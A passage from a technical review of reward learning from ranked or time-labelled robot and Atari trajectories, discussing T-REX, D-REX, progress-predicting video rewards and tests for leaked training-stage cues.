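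HalfCheetah is the most informative task here because its episodes have a fixed length and random starts create no positional cue. The scores below are normalised, and the true-reward policy was trained with the same algorithm.

| HalfCheetah dataset | True reward | Learned reward, all trajectories ranked | Learned reward, best of four settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 48.2 | 43.2 | 55.1 |
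| Medium replay | 44.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Medium expert | 88.9 | 82.3 | 92.5 |
| Expert | 96.2 | 92.6 | 96.1 |

The four settings ranked 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the trajectories. The learned reward matched or beat the true reward when the best setting was chosen for each dataset, and fell about 4 to 7 points short when every trajectory was ranked. Nobody has explained why ranking fewer trajectories helped. In either case, snippets with random starts produced a useful reward. The results changed little when the researchers swapped the positions of 20% of the ranked trajectories. On the medium-expert dataset, for example, the score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

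The same paper includes a 3D city game in which the agent has to reach a goal. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for the true reward and 33.1 for a constant reward. Because a constant reward does almost as well as the true one, this task is a poor test of any reward function, however the snippets are sampled. The paper's other experiments vary the number of ranked trajectories, the training algorithm and the noise in the ranking, but not where the snippets start.

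## Video rewards trained to predict progress

T-REX's start rule brings elapsed time into the learned reward as a side effect, but one family of robot-learning methods uses elapsed time as the training label. The experimenter records successful attempts at a task, usually on video, and trains a network to score later frames higher. *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that, on average, a state late in a successful demonstration is closer to completion than an early one.

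In the simplest version, frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames has the label $t/T$, and training adjusts the network's estimate $V$ to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V(o_1,\dots,o_t)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the frames so far. Naranjo-Campos and colleagues rank pairs of frames instead. If frame $s$ comes before frame $t$ and $r$ is the learned reward, the penalty for the pair is

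$$\log\left(1+e^{\,\alpha(t-s)/T-(r(o_t)-r(o_s))}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how large a lead the later frame should have. With $\alpha=0$, this is T-REX's loss for snippets of one observation each, except that both frames come from the same trajectory and the clock, not a ranking, supplies the label. Naranjo-Campos and colleagues call the restriction to one trajectory essential, because a later step in one attempt need not mean more progress than an earlier step in another.

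Pairing frames within one trajectory removes some training-stage cues. A learner's gait is much the same in both frames, so training on the pair does not change the weight the reward gives to gait. A score counter still orders the pairs correctly because it rises during the attempt.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the time label is exactly right if every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal, actions have predictable results and the demonstrator is optimal. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps left. The time label no longer matches this value when the demonstrator pauses or fumbles, or when the trajectory comes from a learner.

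### Counting frames instead of judging progress

In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used Gemini-1.5-Pro, a model that takes images and text, to estimate how complete a task was at each frame of a robot video. When they supplied the frames in order, the estimates tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned this from training on ordered video.

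A progress estimate that only counts frames can reward a robot for standing still. Suppose demonstrations last 100 frames, and the robot gets 40% of the way through the task in 40 frames and then stops moving. The estimate still climbs to 100% by frame 100. If the reward is the change in this estimate, the robot earns a total of 0.6 after it stops.

Generative Value Learning, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, hides the order:

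1. Sample 30 frames from the video.
2. Show the first frame as the starting point.
3. Shuffle the frames and ask for a completion percentage for each, with the earlier answers in view.
4. Put the estimates back in chronological order.

The first frame has to stay in place because many videos also look plausible when played backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a warning that the robot's skill level is unknown.

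Ma and colleagues evaluate the estimates by their rank correlation with the true frame order. A good model should score close to 1 on expert videos. But a model that counts frames scores 1 on every video, including failures, so the measure is informative only if the order is hidden from the model. The scores for successful and failed attempts had largely the same distribution until the frames were shuffled, which separated the two distributions.

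The correlation helped distinguish successes from failures, but far from perfectly. Ma and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes on each of six simulated two-armed tasks, using a policy that succeeded about half the time. They classed an episode as a success if its correlation exceeded 0.5. This rule classified 71% of episodes correctly, or 75% when the prompt included one worked example.

Showing the model one frame at a time also prevents counting, but the model apparently needs other frames for comparison. On a subset of one robot dataset, the average correlation was −0.08 with single frames and 0.74 with the shuffled set.

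Frame order can also make a reward more useful. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that match the frames of an attempt to those of a demonstration. If the matching ignores order, moving forward and then back can earn as much as waiting and then moving forward. They restricted each frame to matches near the same timestep and compared short runs of frames instead of single ones. Their method averaged 61.1% success over nine tasks, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier method. The restriction assumes the robot moves at about the demonstrator's speed, so it would penalise a slow but correct attempt.

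These experiments use single videos, or an attempt and its demonstration, and none fits a reward to ranked trajectories. T-REX's Atari network also takes only four frames as input, so it cannot count frames as Gemini did.

### Playing demonstrations backwards

A network can also learn to count frames. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward network on videos and written instructions, labelling each frame $t/T$ if the video matched the instruction and zero if it showed another task. They warn that a network given every frame's position can "cheat" by predicting progress from the positions, so they give it only the first frame's position.

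Training can also use simulated failures made from successful demonstrations. The method cuts a demonstration at a random frame $i$, appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order, and labels the reversed part with falling progress. For a demonstration of $T=100$ frames, with $i=60$ and $k=20$, the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The loss penalises a network that counts frames, because it would predict 0.80 at the end. If the cut comes just after the robot grasps a cup, the reversed part looks like the robot letting go.

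In the most relevant test, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on each of 17 simulated tasks that the reward network had not seen. For each task, they collected videos from various points in the agent's training and sorted them into two failures, two near-successes and two successes. The table gives the rank correlation between the learned reward and the correct order of these three groups. It also gives the correlation between reward and time on unseen successful demonstrations. Video-Language Critic is an earlier method that trains a model to score later frames higher.

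| Reward model | Correlation with time, successful demonstrations | Ranking of the agent's attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without reversed video | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With every frame's position | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Giving the network every frame's position improved the fit to successful demonstrations but worsened the ranking of attempts. Selecting a model by its fit to demonstrations would therefore have favoured the model that ranked attempts less accurately. Zhang and colleagues think the network probably learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

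The positions have a modest effect. With three groups, swapping two neighbouring groups in the ranking lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. If the figures are averages over the 17 tasks, the drop from 0.82 to 0.71 equals about four such swaps in total, and the drop from 0.82 to 0.56 without reversed video equals about nine.

This test is directly relevant to ranked trajectories because the videos come from a learner at different stages of training, and their correct order depends on how well the learner did. However, the reward network was trained only on demonstrations, so the test shows how a progress reward scores a learner's attempts, but not what a network would learn from a ranking of them. The ablations also use the altered rewards only to score videos, not to train agents.

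Liu and colleagues give their network no positions at all. It receives two frames from a demonstration, numbered $u$ and $v$, and predicts the signed gap between them:

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The gap is negative when the two frames are in reverse order. During reinforcement learning, each step's reward is the predicted gap between the frames before and after it, plus a success signal.

Because of the reversed pairs, standing still earns no reward. When the demonstrator pauses, the frames look alike, and the network is trained on them in both orders, with labels $d$ and $-d$, which average to zero. If training used only forward pairs, the average would be positive and standing still would be rewarded.

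In an ablation, Liu and colleagues found that removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced success on two tasks, pushing an object with a stick and putting a basketball through a hoop. Failed grasps are common in both, and the network trained without reversed pairs scored them as partial success. The learning curves showing these drops are averaged over eight runs. The full method learned fastest and reached the highest success rate on 9 of 10 simulated tasks.

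Tasks with back-and-forth movement remain difficult. For example, a hand may look the same reaching for a drawer, four steps from the end, as it does withdrawing, one step from the end. The network can only learn to predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it a window of earlier frames so it can tell the two apart.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that reversed video also has a more basic limit, since it contains only states from the original demonstrations. If a real robot drops a cup and it rolls off the table, the network receives a scene that no reversed demonstration contains.

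### Labelling the stages of a task

Subtask labels tie progress to what the robot has completed. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) used human annotators or simulator code to label the current subtask in every frame. They treated the subtask's index, which rises with each completed subtask, as the true reward and trained the reward network to minimise the EPIC distance to it. Because the index is constant within a subtask, they added a term that makes later frames score higher, but only for expert demonstrations.

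They then trained an agent on the reward, collected its imperfect attempts, and used them to refine the network. If the video stops matching the current subtask closely enough, their procedure marks the subtask as failed and assigns all remaining frames to it. The label therefore stops rising when an attempt stalls, however long the stall lasts.

On a real furniture-assembly task, agents trained on this reward improved from 1.10 to 2.45 completed subtasks over 150 episodes. Agents trained on two other learned rewards improved from 1.10 to 1.25 and from 1.05 to 1.10. In simulated ablations, reported as learning curves, removing the EPIC loss, the subtask information or the later-is-higher term reduced performance. Refining the network on imperfect attempts helped. Elapsed time therefore seems to be a useful label within a subtask, at least for expert demonstrations.

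*SARM* (2025) describes a simpler scheme that gives each subtask a share of the total progress and interpolates by time within it. This keeps a slow first subtask from taking up most of the scale, but a fumble within a subtask still counts as progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) corrects this by lowering the label during errors marked by annotators. For example, if a subtask covers progress from 0.4 to 0.6 over 100 frames and an error lasts from frame 50 to frame 70, the label rises to 0.50, falls at the same rate to 0.46, and then climbs faster to reach 0.6 on time. The label now moves in the right direction, but the size of the fall depends mainly on how long the error lasts. Dropping an object and nudging it slightly would lower the label by the same amount if both errors took 20 frames.

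### Adding comparisons between attempts

A failed attempt has no obvious progress curve, but it is easy to rank below an expert's. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model to predict both $t/T$ on expert videos and which of two videos better completes an instruction. The pairs include a success with a failure, a demonstration with its reversal, and videos of different tasks. The researchers sample eight frames from every video so that the model cannot use length as a proxy for quality.

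The training set contains over a million recordings. The resulting model improved on earlier reward models by 14% on average in rank correlation and by a relative 32% in separating successful from poorer attempts. The paper reports that the comparisons helped even when the training data contained only expert demonstrations.

Robometer, like T-REX, learns to compare whole attempts, but the comparison affects its reward less directly. T-REX compares attempts by their summed rewards, while Robometer uses a separate output that shares only the underlying layers with its progress estimate. Robometer can therefore learn to rank attempts by a cue that separates experts from failures without using that cue in the reward, although the cue may still influence the reward through the shared layers.

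Nie and colleagues object that comparing whole attempts does not determine how to score the moments within them. A failed attempt can keep some of its progress, and a successful one can include a drop and a recovery. The same objection applies to T-REX's snippet labels.

Their alternative is to mark events in real recordings, such as stalls, losses and recoveries, without assigning a progress value to each frame. If $p_a$ is the estimate before a loss, $p_r$ the estimate after recovery and $m$ a margin, a frame during the loss with estimate $p_t$ has the penalty

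$$\max\left(0,\;p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m\right)^2$$

With $p_a=0.60$, $p_r=0.58$ and $m=0.10$, the penalty disappears once $p_t$ falls to 0.48. Time labels on normal successful recordings set the overall scale.

Nie and colleagues took one model trained on time labels and trained it further with either event labels or comparisons between attempts. They then used the resulting rewards to train agents in four simulated tasks, with five runs each. Event labels increased success more than comparisons did. This controlled test is the most direct evidence here about ranked trajectories, since it compares two ways of using imperfect attempts and measures the agents' behaviour. But its comparisons follow Robometer's approach, so it doesn't show how T-REX's loss would have performed.

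On three real insertion tasks, 30 minutes of training led to 60.0% success with the event-based reward, 37.8% with Robometer's and 23.3% with a reward for success alone. The event-based model in this experiment was also built on a newer vision-language model than Robometer was, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

### How much a false rise can cost

Nie and colleagues add $\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t$ to the task's own reward at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and set the progress estimate to zero once the episode has ended. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the additions sum to

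$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t(\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t)=\gamma^N p_N-p_0=-p_0$$

The starting estimate $p_0$ does not depend on what the agent does. A faulty progress estimate can slow learning by crediting the wrong actions, but it cannot change which policy is best under the combined reward.

Zhang and colleagues instead use the progress estimate itself as the reward at every step, add a bonus for success, and end the episode when the agent succeeds. The bonus therefore has to outweigh the reward the agent could collect by waiting just short of the goal, which is the problem described earlier for tasks that end in success. T-REX has no such bonus, so a similar error could do more damage there than in most of these robot experiments.

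### Tests on failed and stalled attempts

Some tests of progress models still favour frame counting. *SRPO* (2025) describes a benchmark that applies four measures to 700 successful and 300 failed attempts. A frame counter gets a perfect score on two of them, the correlation with frame number and the share of steps on which progress rises. The other two measure how far the scores of successes and failures differ, and a frame counter cannot tell these apart if the videos are equally long.

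*RoboReward* (2026) tests models' end-of-episode scores on a five-point scale. Its own model was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5 mini at 0.691. In one example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. *HELP* (2026) notes that this benchmark mainly covers short tasks and coarse final scores. It therefore cannot show whether a model's estimate rises while the robot is making no progress.

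*ARS* (2026) looks at changes between neighbouring frames. In one analysis, the system received no outcome labels, and its predicted progress rose in about 78% of intervals in attempts it classified as successful and 27% in those it classified as failed. A model that only counted frames would predict a rise in every interval in both groups. Some rises in failed attempts are correct, because a robot can make progress before it fails. Two other models in the study had the opposite fault to frame counting, predicting no change for 77% and 80% of video segments.

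Progress models also have difficulty with repeated actions. In a *ProgressCompass* (2026) task with eight button presses, a progress model gave nearly the same value after every press. Giving five such models the current step of the task cut their errors by about four fifths. *RoboLongR* (2026) warns that a high progress estimate does not show that the robot completed the earlier steps. A model needs to keep track of earlier frames to address both problems, but a longer history can also make it easier for the model to count frames.

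## Changes in how the learner acts: when training order is the ranking

As a simulated robot trains, its actions usually become less random, its movements smoother and its gait steadier, and it reaches speeds and postures that earlier checkpoints never reached. These changes show up in the joint angles and speeds that make up each observation. An experimenter can mask a score counter, but can't mask these numbers without also removing the information about how well the robot is running.

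T-REX's reward networks for robot tasks score each observation separately and add up the scores, which limits the habits they can reward. If the robot keeps its back level for more of each stride at late checkpoints, the network can score observations with a level back higher. It cannot reward a regular rhythm directly, because it never receives successive observations together, but a jerky gait often shows up as high joint speeds, which it can score. Rewarding smoothness may do no harm, since smooth running is often fast, but an agent can also move smoothly by hardly moving.

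### How clearly behaviour reveals the training stage

An experiment by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, gives an idea of how easily a network can recognise a learner's stage from its behaviour, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept an early checkpoint and the final one. From these they built six datasets of individual steps, each step being one observation and the action taken. The final checkpoint supplied 10% to 90% of the steps in each dataset, and the early one supplied the rest. A network learned to predict which dataset each step came from, and the method used these predictions to estimate the probability that the better policy had produced the step.

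The estimates matched the correct checkpoint for more than 99.9% of steps on all four robots. The network trained on these same steps without the checkpoint labels, so it could not have memorised them. An expert checked five steps, but only to determine which of the two groups was the good one.

The task is harder for T-REX because its network does not receive actions and many of its checkpoints are close together in training. The two Ant checkpoints in this experiment were far apart, with average returns of 1,266 and 6,766. Still, the result makes it plausible that a reward network can recognise late-training behaviour from very little information.

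Pan and colleagues also trained agents on a reward derived from these estimates, which they kept refining as the agents learned. The agents did much better than the early checkpoint but never matched the final one. On HalfCheetah, their average return was 8,751, compared with 4,030 for the early checkpoint and 15,948 for the final one. That is reasonable for a method meant to imitate good behaviour, but T-REX is meant to exceed its recordings, and a reward for resembling the latest checkpoint would work against that.

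### The robots ranked by training order

Brown and colleagues tested whether T-REX could learn from training order alone, with nobody ranking the attempts. They used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant, which have to move forward fast without falling.

They trained each robot with PPO on the true reward for 500 training steps, saved the policy every five steps, and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 observations from each checkpoint. They grouped the worst of these trajectories into overlapping sets, called stages. The HalfCheetah stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories, the Hopper stages the worst 9, 12 and 18, and the Ant stages the worst 12 and 40. They ranked each set once by true return and once by when PPO produced each trajectory.

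For each stage, they trained five reward networks on 5,000 random pairs of 50-observation snippets. The new agent's reward was the average of the five outputs, plus the simulator's usual penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distance travelled over five PPO runs, with five test episodes from each.

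| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | Ranked by return | Ranked by time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 ± 1.89 | 51.39 ± 4.52 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 ± 10.96 | 54.90 ± 2.29 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 ± 3.84 | 154.67 ± 57.43 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 ± 3.21 | 10.66 ± 3.76 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 ± 1.68 | 11.41 ± 0.56 |
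| Hopper, stage 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 ± 0.37 | 11.17 ± 0.60 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 ± 2.86 | 5.55 ± 5.86 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 ± 2.50 | 1.28 ± 0.28 |

Ranking by return and ranking by time each produced the longer distance in four of the eight stages, and both beat the best demonstration in every stage except Ant stage 2. The clearest disadvantage of ranking by time is in Hopper stage 3. Ranking by return produced an agent almost as good as one trained on the true reward, which travelled 15.94, while ranking by time produced one that travelled about 30% less far. In HalfCheetah stage 3, the agents trained with the time ranking travelled further on average, but their distances varied so much that the difference means little.

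Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered agents outperformed both imitation baselines in every stage except Ant stage 2. Their figures show another exception in Hopper stage 3, where the distance travelled with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, was 12.63.

Neither ranking worked in Ant stage 2. An agent that copied the demonstrations travelled 26.56, several times as far as either T-REX agent. The time-ordered agents stayed near the start in all their runs, as the small standard deviation shows. A reward for calm movement could cause this, but so could one that let the robot fall over immediately, and Brown and colleagues do not describe what the agents did. They attribute the failure under the return ranking to a weak correlation between the learned reward and the true one, so training order can be only part of the problem.

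### What the robot results support

Training order was a usable substitute for a ranking by return on HalfCheetah and, less consistently, on Hopper. This is less surprising the more closely the two orders matched, but Brown and colleagues don't report how much they differed. If PPO improved at almost every checkpoint, the two rankings were nearly identical and the second experiment largely repeated the first. T-REX's tolerance of moderate labelling errors may also have helped on Hopper.

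The choice of recordings probably helped too. The worst trajectories of a training run mostly come from its early part, when a learner tends to improve fastest. An experimenter without the true return could not have selected the same sets, and a full training run may include a long stretch with no improvement. Suppose a learner improves over its first 50 checkpoints and then stays level for 50 more. In about a quarter of all pairs, both trajectories then come from the level stretch, where any difference in return is luck. Ranking by time labels the later trajectory better in every such pair, so a gait that keeps drifting predicts all of these labels even though skill predicts none of them. If the ranking were by return, these labels would be random and the drift would not help predict them.

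Comparing the two rankings also cannot show how much either reward depended on gait. Both rankings used the same recordings, so a posture that changes as the robot speeds up correlates with both.

Pictures of the HalfCheetah agents suggest that the demonstrator's gait carried over. The agent trained on stage 1, where the demonstrator crawled, also crawled, but much faster. The stage 2 agent had a steadier version of the best demonstration's gait, and the stage 3 agent's gait was close to optimal. This would be expected from a reward for both speed and posture, but also from a reward for speed alone if crawling is the easiest fast gait for PPO to find. In either case, the stage 1 agents did more than reproduce the demonstrator's posture, since they travelled about four times as far as the best demonstration.

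Screen cues, episode length and position within the episode could not reveal the ranking in these recordings, so the experiment does not test them. A time-ordered ranking on Atari would involve the on-screen displays and differences in episode length that the robot recordings lacked, and Brown and colleagues did not try one. The robot results therefore give no reason to relax masking or to expect time-ordered Atari recordings to work equally well.

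### Ranking by added noise

D-REX, the relative of T-REX mentioned earlier, avoids training order by making its own bad attempts:

1. Train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. This is behavioural cloning, and the resulting policy is the clone.
2. Run the clone, but replace its action with a random one on a set fraction of steps.
3. Repeat this for several noise levels, and rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
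4. Fit a reward with the T-REX loss and train a new agent on it.

For their robots, Brown and colleagues cloned a single 1,000-step demonstration and made five recordings at each of 20 noise levels. For Atari, they cloned ten demonstrations and made 20 recordings at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play and that more noise makes the clone worse. In their tests on two robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

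The resulting agents often outperformed the demonstrator. On HalfCheetah, the demonstration returned 187.7, the clone averaged −115.9 and the D-REX agent averaged 972.9. On Hopper, the best demonstration returned 1,167.9 and the agent averaged 2,072.0, although with a standard deviation of 1,574.2. The Atari agents also mostly beat their demonstrations.

Every recording comes from the same clone, so training time cannot explain the ranking. The noise level alone determines the rank. Noise lowers the return, but it also makes movement jerky, whether or not the task rewards smoothness. Jerkiness can therefore predict the labels better than the points in a snippet can. At noise levels of 25% and 50%, for example, a 50-step snippet contains an average of 12.5 and 25 random actions, and counting them would order more than 99% of such pairs correctly. The network does not receive the actions, but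 it may be able to detect many of the random ones from their effects.

Brown and colleagues see the added noise as a way to identify relevant features. They argue that a feature more common in noisier trajectories is probably inversely related to the reward, and that a feature equally common at all noise levels probably has no effect on it. This is a sensible default, but adding noise makes trajectories jerkier whatever the task, so we cannot use this reasoning to tell whether the task penalises jerkiness.

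The argument is also unreliable when a demonstrator makes a consistent mistake. If a driver always brakes too early, the clone will too, and the least noisy recordings, which rank highest, will contain the most early braking. On Atari, Brown and colleagues placed do-nothing recordings at the bottom of the ranking. Because these recordings are perfectly steady, they provide a partial check on a reward for smoothness.

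### Objections to the noise ranking

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three trajectories with increasing noise, and let $a$ be the gap between the total rewards of the first and the second, and $b$ the gap between the second and the third. The loss is

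$$\log(1+e^{-a})+\log(1+e^{-b})+\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$$

For any fixed value of $a+b$, this is smallest when $a=b$, so the middle trajectory's total should lie halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same spacing as 0%, 1% and 100%.

The calculation assumes that the network can set the three totals independently. But a trajectory with 1% noise often contains nearly the same observations as one without noise, so a single reward function would tend to give them similar totals. This makes the extreme example less realistic, though the loss still pushes towards even spacing.

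Chen and colleagues then measured how noise affected trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. The shape of the decline depended on the task, and an S-shaped curve fitted it well:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, and the other four parameters set the height, steepness and position of the curve. The average $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.996 for this curve and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

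An alternative, self-supervised reward regression, starts with a rough reward and policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It adds different levels of noise to the policy, estimates how the rough reward declines as noise increases, and fits a curve to these estimates. It then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve at the noise level used to generate it. Agents trained on the new rewards improved on the demonstrations by an average of 163% on HalfCheetah, 192% on Hopper and 141% on Ant, compared with 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX.

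The learned rewards also correlated more strongly with the true reward than D-REX's did on all three robots, at 0.94 to 0.97. The size of the gap on Hopper is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give D-REX's correlation there as 0.797 in their introduction and −0.023 in their results.

This method corrects the spacing between noise levels, but noise still affects both the robot's movements and the target. Each trajectory's target still depends only on its noise level, so a network that could detect that level from the movements would fit the target perfectly without learning anything else about the task. The agents' better performance is evidence that the networks learned more than the noise level. The correlation is less informative where the recordings themselves contain noise, because smoothness and return then rise together.

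A year later, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) raised two more problems. The effect of a random action depends on when it happens. A hopping robot may recover from one in mid-air but fall from one on landing, so two trajectories with the same noise level can differ greatly in quality. Random actions also produce only some kinds of bad performance. The revised method degrades the policy systematically instead, and the resulting rewards correlated with the true reward about as well or better.

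Pan and colleagues add that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. They also point out, when discussing a different method that treats poor behaviour as nearly random, that real demonstrators often struggle with particular skills but otherwise perform well. Both points are reasonable, but they did not test D-REX, so they have not shown how much either point affects its results.

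### Checkpoints and noise compared

Tien and colleagues compared the two kinds of recording in Reacher, the arm task in which their main agent learned to spin. They fitted rewards to recordings from checkpoints and to recordings of an expert with added noise, and plotted the true returns of the resulting trajectories. Rewards fitted to the noisy expert recordings did about as well as those fitted to the checkpoint recordings, or better.

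Switching to checkpoints did not fix the poor results in Reacher, so noisy recordings are unlikely to have been the main cause. The comparison is weaker evidence about training-stage cues, because recordings of either kind can contain features that rise and fall with performance, and the two sets may have covered different behaviour. A similar result could mean that the cues were equally damaging in both sets, or that some other fault limited the agents in both. The comparison also covers only one task, which has no score counter or change of level.

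### Modelling how the learner updates

Recordings of a learner can contain information that an expert's lack. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, whose mistakes show which situations to avoid. Its method, LOGEL, uses the changes between successive policies without assuming that each policy is better than the one before.

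LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner changes its policy in the direction that increases its expected return fastest. If $\theta_t$ stands for the policy's parameters after $t$ updates, $\alpha_t$ for the size of the next update and $\omega$ for the unknown reward weights, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_t J_t\,\omega$$

The matrix $J_t$ gives how much a small change in each policy parameter would change the expected total of each feature. The observer looks for the weights that make the predicted updates match the real ones most closely.

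An example shows how this can separate a goal from a side effect. Suppose a robot's policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to its speed and 1 to its steadiness, and raising the second adds 1 to its steadiness only. A learner that cares only about speed will change the first parameter and leave the second alone. Both speed and steadiness then rise over training, so a ranking by time is consistent with a reward for either. With an update size of 1, LOGEL solves

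$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\omega_{\text{speed}}\\\omega_{\text{steady}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row gives steadiness a weight of zero, because a learner rewarded for steadiness would also have changed the second parameter. The first row then gives speed a weight of 1.

LOGEL cannot separate two features if every parameter changes them in the same proportion. It also needs a list of features that includes the real goal, and such a list is much easier to write for a robot than for an Atari screen. If the learner becomes less random for some other reason, such as a schedule that reduces exploration, LOGEL may wrongly attribute the change to the reward.

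In practice, the observer usually has only trajectories, grouped by the policy that produced them. LOGEL first estimates each policy by behavioural cloning, which requires the learner's actions, and then alternates between estimating the update sizes and the reward weights. Under further assumptions, the error in the weights shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of trajectories. Watching more updates does not remove the error from poor estimates of $J_t$, although that error had no visible effect on the weights recovered in the experiments.

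Jacq and colleagues introduced the problem of learning from a learner in 2019, but they assumed that each new policy improves on the last and that the learner has an added incentive to keep its actions varied. In the standard form of this framework, an ideal update makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, so the new policy shows how the learner values its actions relative to one another. Their method also aims to recover the reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* points out that people and many algorithms do not improve constantly.

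Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the weaker assumption described at the start, which allows individual updates to make the learner worse but does not guarantee that the reward values needed to train a new agent can be recovered.

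## How to test a learned reward for leaked cues, and how to repair it

Experimenters usually check a reward network by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are pairs of snippets not used in training. If these come from the same checkpoints as the training pairs, the check can't detect a leaked cue, because the cue predicts their order too. In the three-checkpoint example, a reward that uses only the cue orders every held-out pair correctly, while one that counts points orders 81% correctly, so an experimenter who chose by accuracy would keep the reward that uses the cue. Training on the first eight of 12 checkpoints and testing on the last four also fails to detect the cue if it keeps rising.

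Tien and colleagues found a similar gap between test accuracy and agent performance when they simulated imperfect labellers. Some labellers made occasional random errors, and others skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor. The rewards learned from these labels were at least as accurate in tests as those learned from perfect labels, but agents trained with these rewards did far worse. Rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

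### Plotting predicted return against true return

Brown and colleagues used a more demanding check. They gathered trajectories of widely varying quality, including some much better than any demonstration, and added up the network's predicted rewards over each one. They rescaled these totals to the range of the true returns and plotted them against the true returns. If the reward extrapolates well, the points keep rising along a straight line beyond the best demonstration.

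The plots mostly agreed with how the trained agents performed. Extrapolation was accurate in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the agents scored between 1.2 and 7 times as much as the best demonstration. The correlation was weaker in Hero, where the agent scored zero, and in Pong, where it improved on the demonstrations but still lost on average. It was also weaker for the Ant robot, whose agent did worse than its best demonstration in stage 2.

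Q\*bert was the exception. Its plot was poor, but the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by using the trick described earlier. A plot covers only the trajectories the experimenter includes, so it can miss behaviour, good or bad, that the agent discovers later.

A plot made from a single training run can also fail to show that a reward relies on a cue. Suppose the learner in the three-checkpoint example goes on to a fourth and a fifth checkpoint, with the cue and the average points both rising to 4 and then 5. A reward that uses only the cue would still produce a nearly straight line far beyond the demonstrations, because the better trajectories come from later in training and so have more of the cue. The plot would reveal the problem only if the cue levelled off while the learner was still improving, or if trajectories from the same checkpoint differed in return and the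 reward did not reflect the difference.

### Tests that separate the cue from the task

A quick first step is to train a second reward network on the suspected cue alone, such as the cropped score counter or the timestep at which each snippet starts. This network should be trained with the same ranking, sampling rule and loss as the full network, then tested on new trajectories. If it orders only about half of the pairs correctly, the cue by itself does not predict the labels. If it does nearly as well as the full network, the cue could have leaked into the full network's reward, although that network may have learned something else. With T-REX's start rule and games of equal length, a network that receives only the timestep should order nearly every pair correctly.

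If the true reward is available, the experimenter can also count how often points alone order the pairs of snippets correctly. In the three-checkpoint example, points alone give 81% accuracy, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using something else as well. In a real game, that could be a leaked cue or legitimate progress, such as bricks already cleared.

To find out whether a network uses the cue, the experimenter can take recorded frames, change only the cue, and compare the predicted rewards before and after. On Atari, this could mean repainting a score of 50 as 500 in all four frames of the input. Even a small shift in the predicted reward matters, because it adds up over a snippet. The new value should be plausible at that point in the game, because a network may respond unpredictably to frames unlike any it has seen. This test doesn't work for most robot gaits, since changing the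 joint speeds also changes how fast the robot is running.

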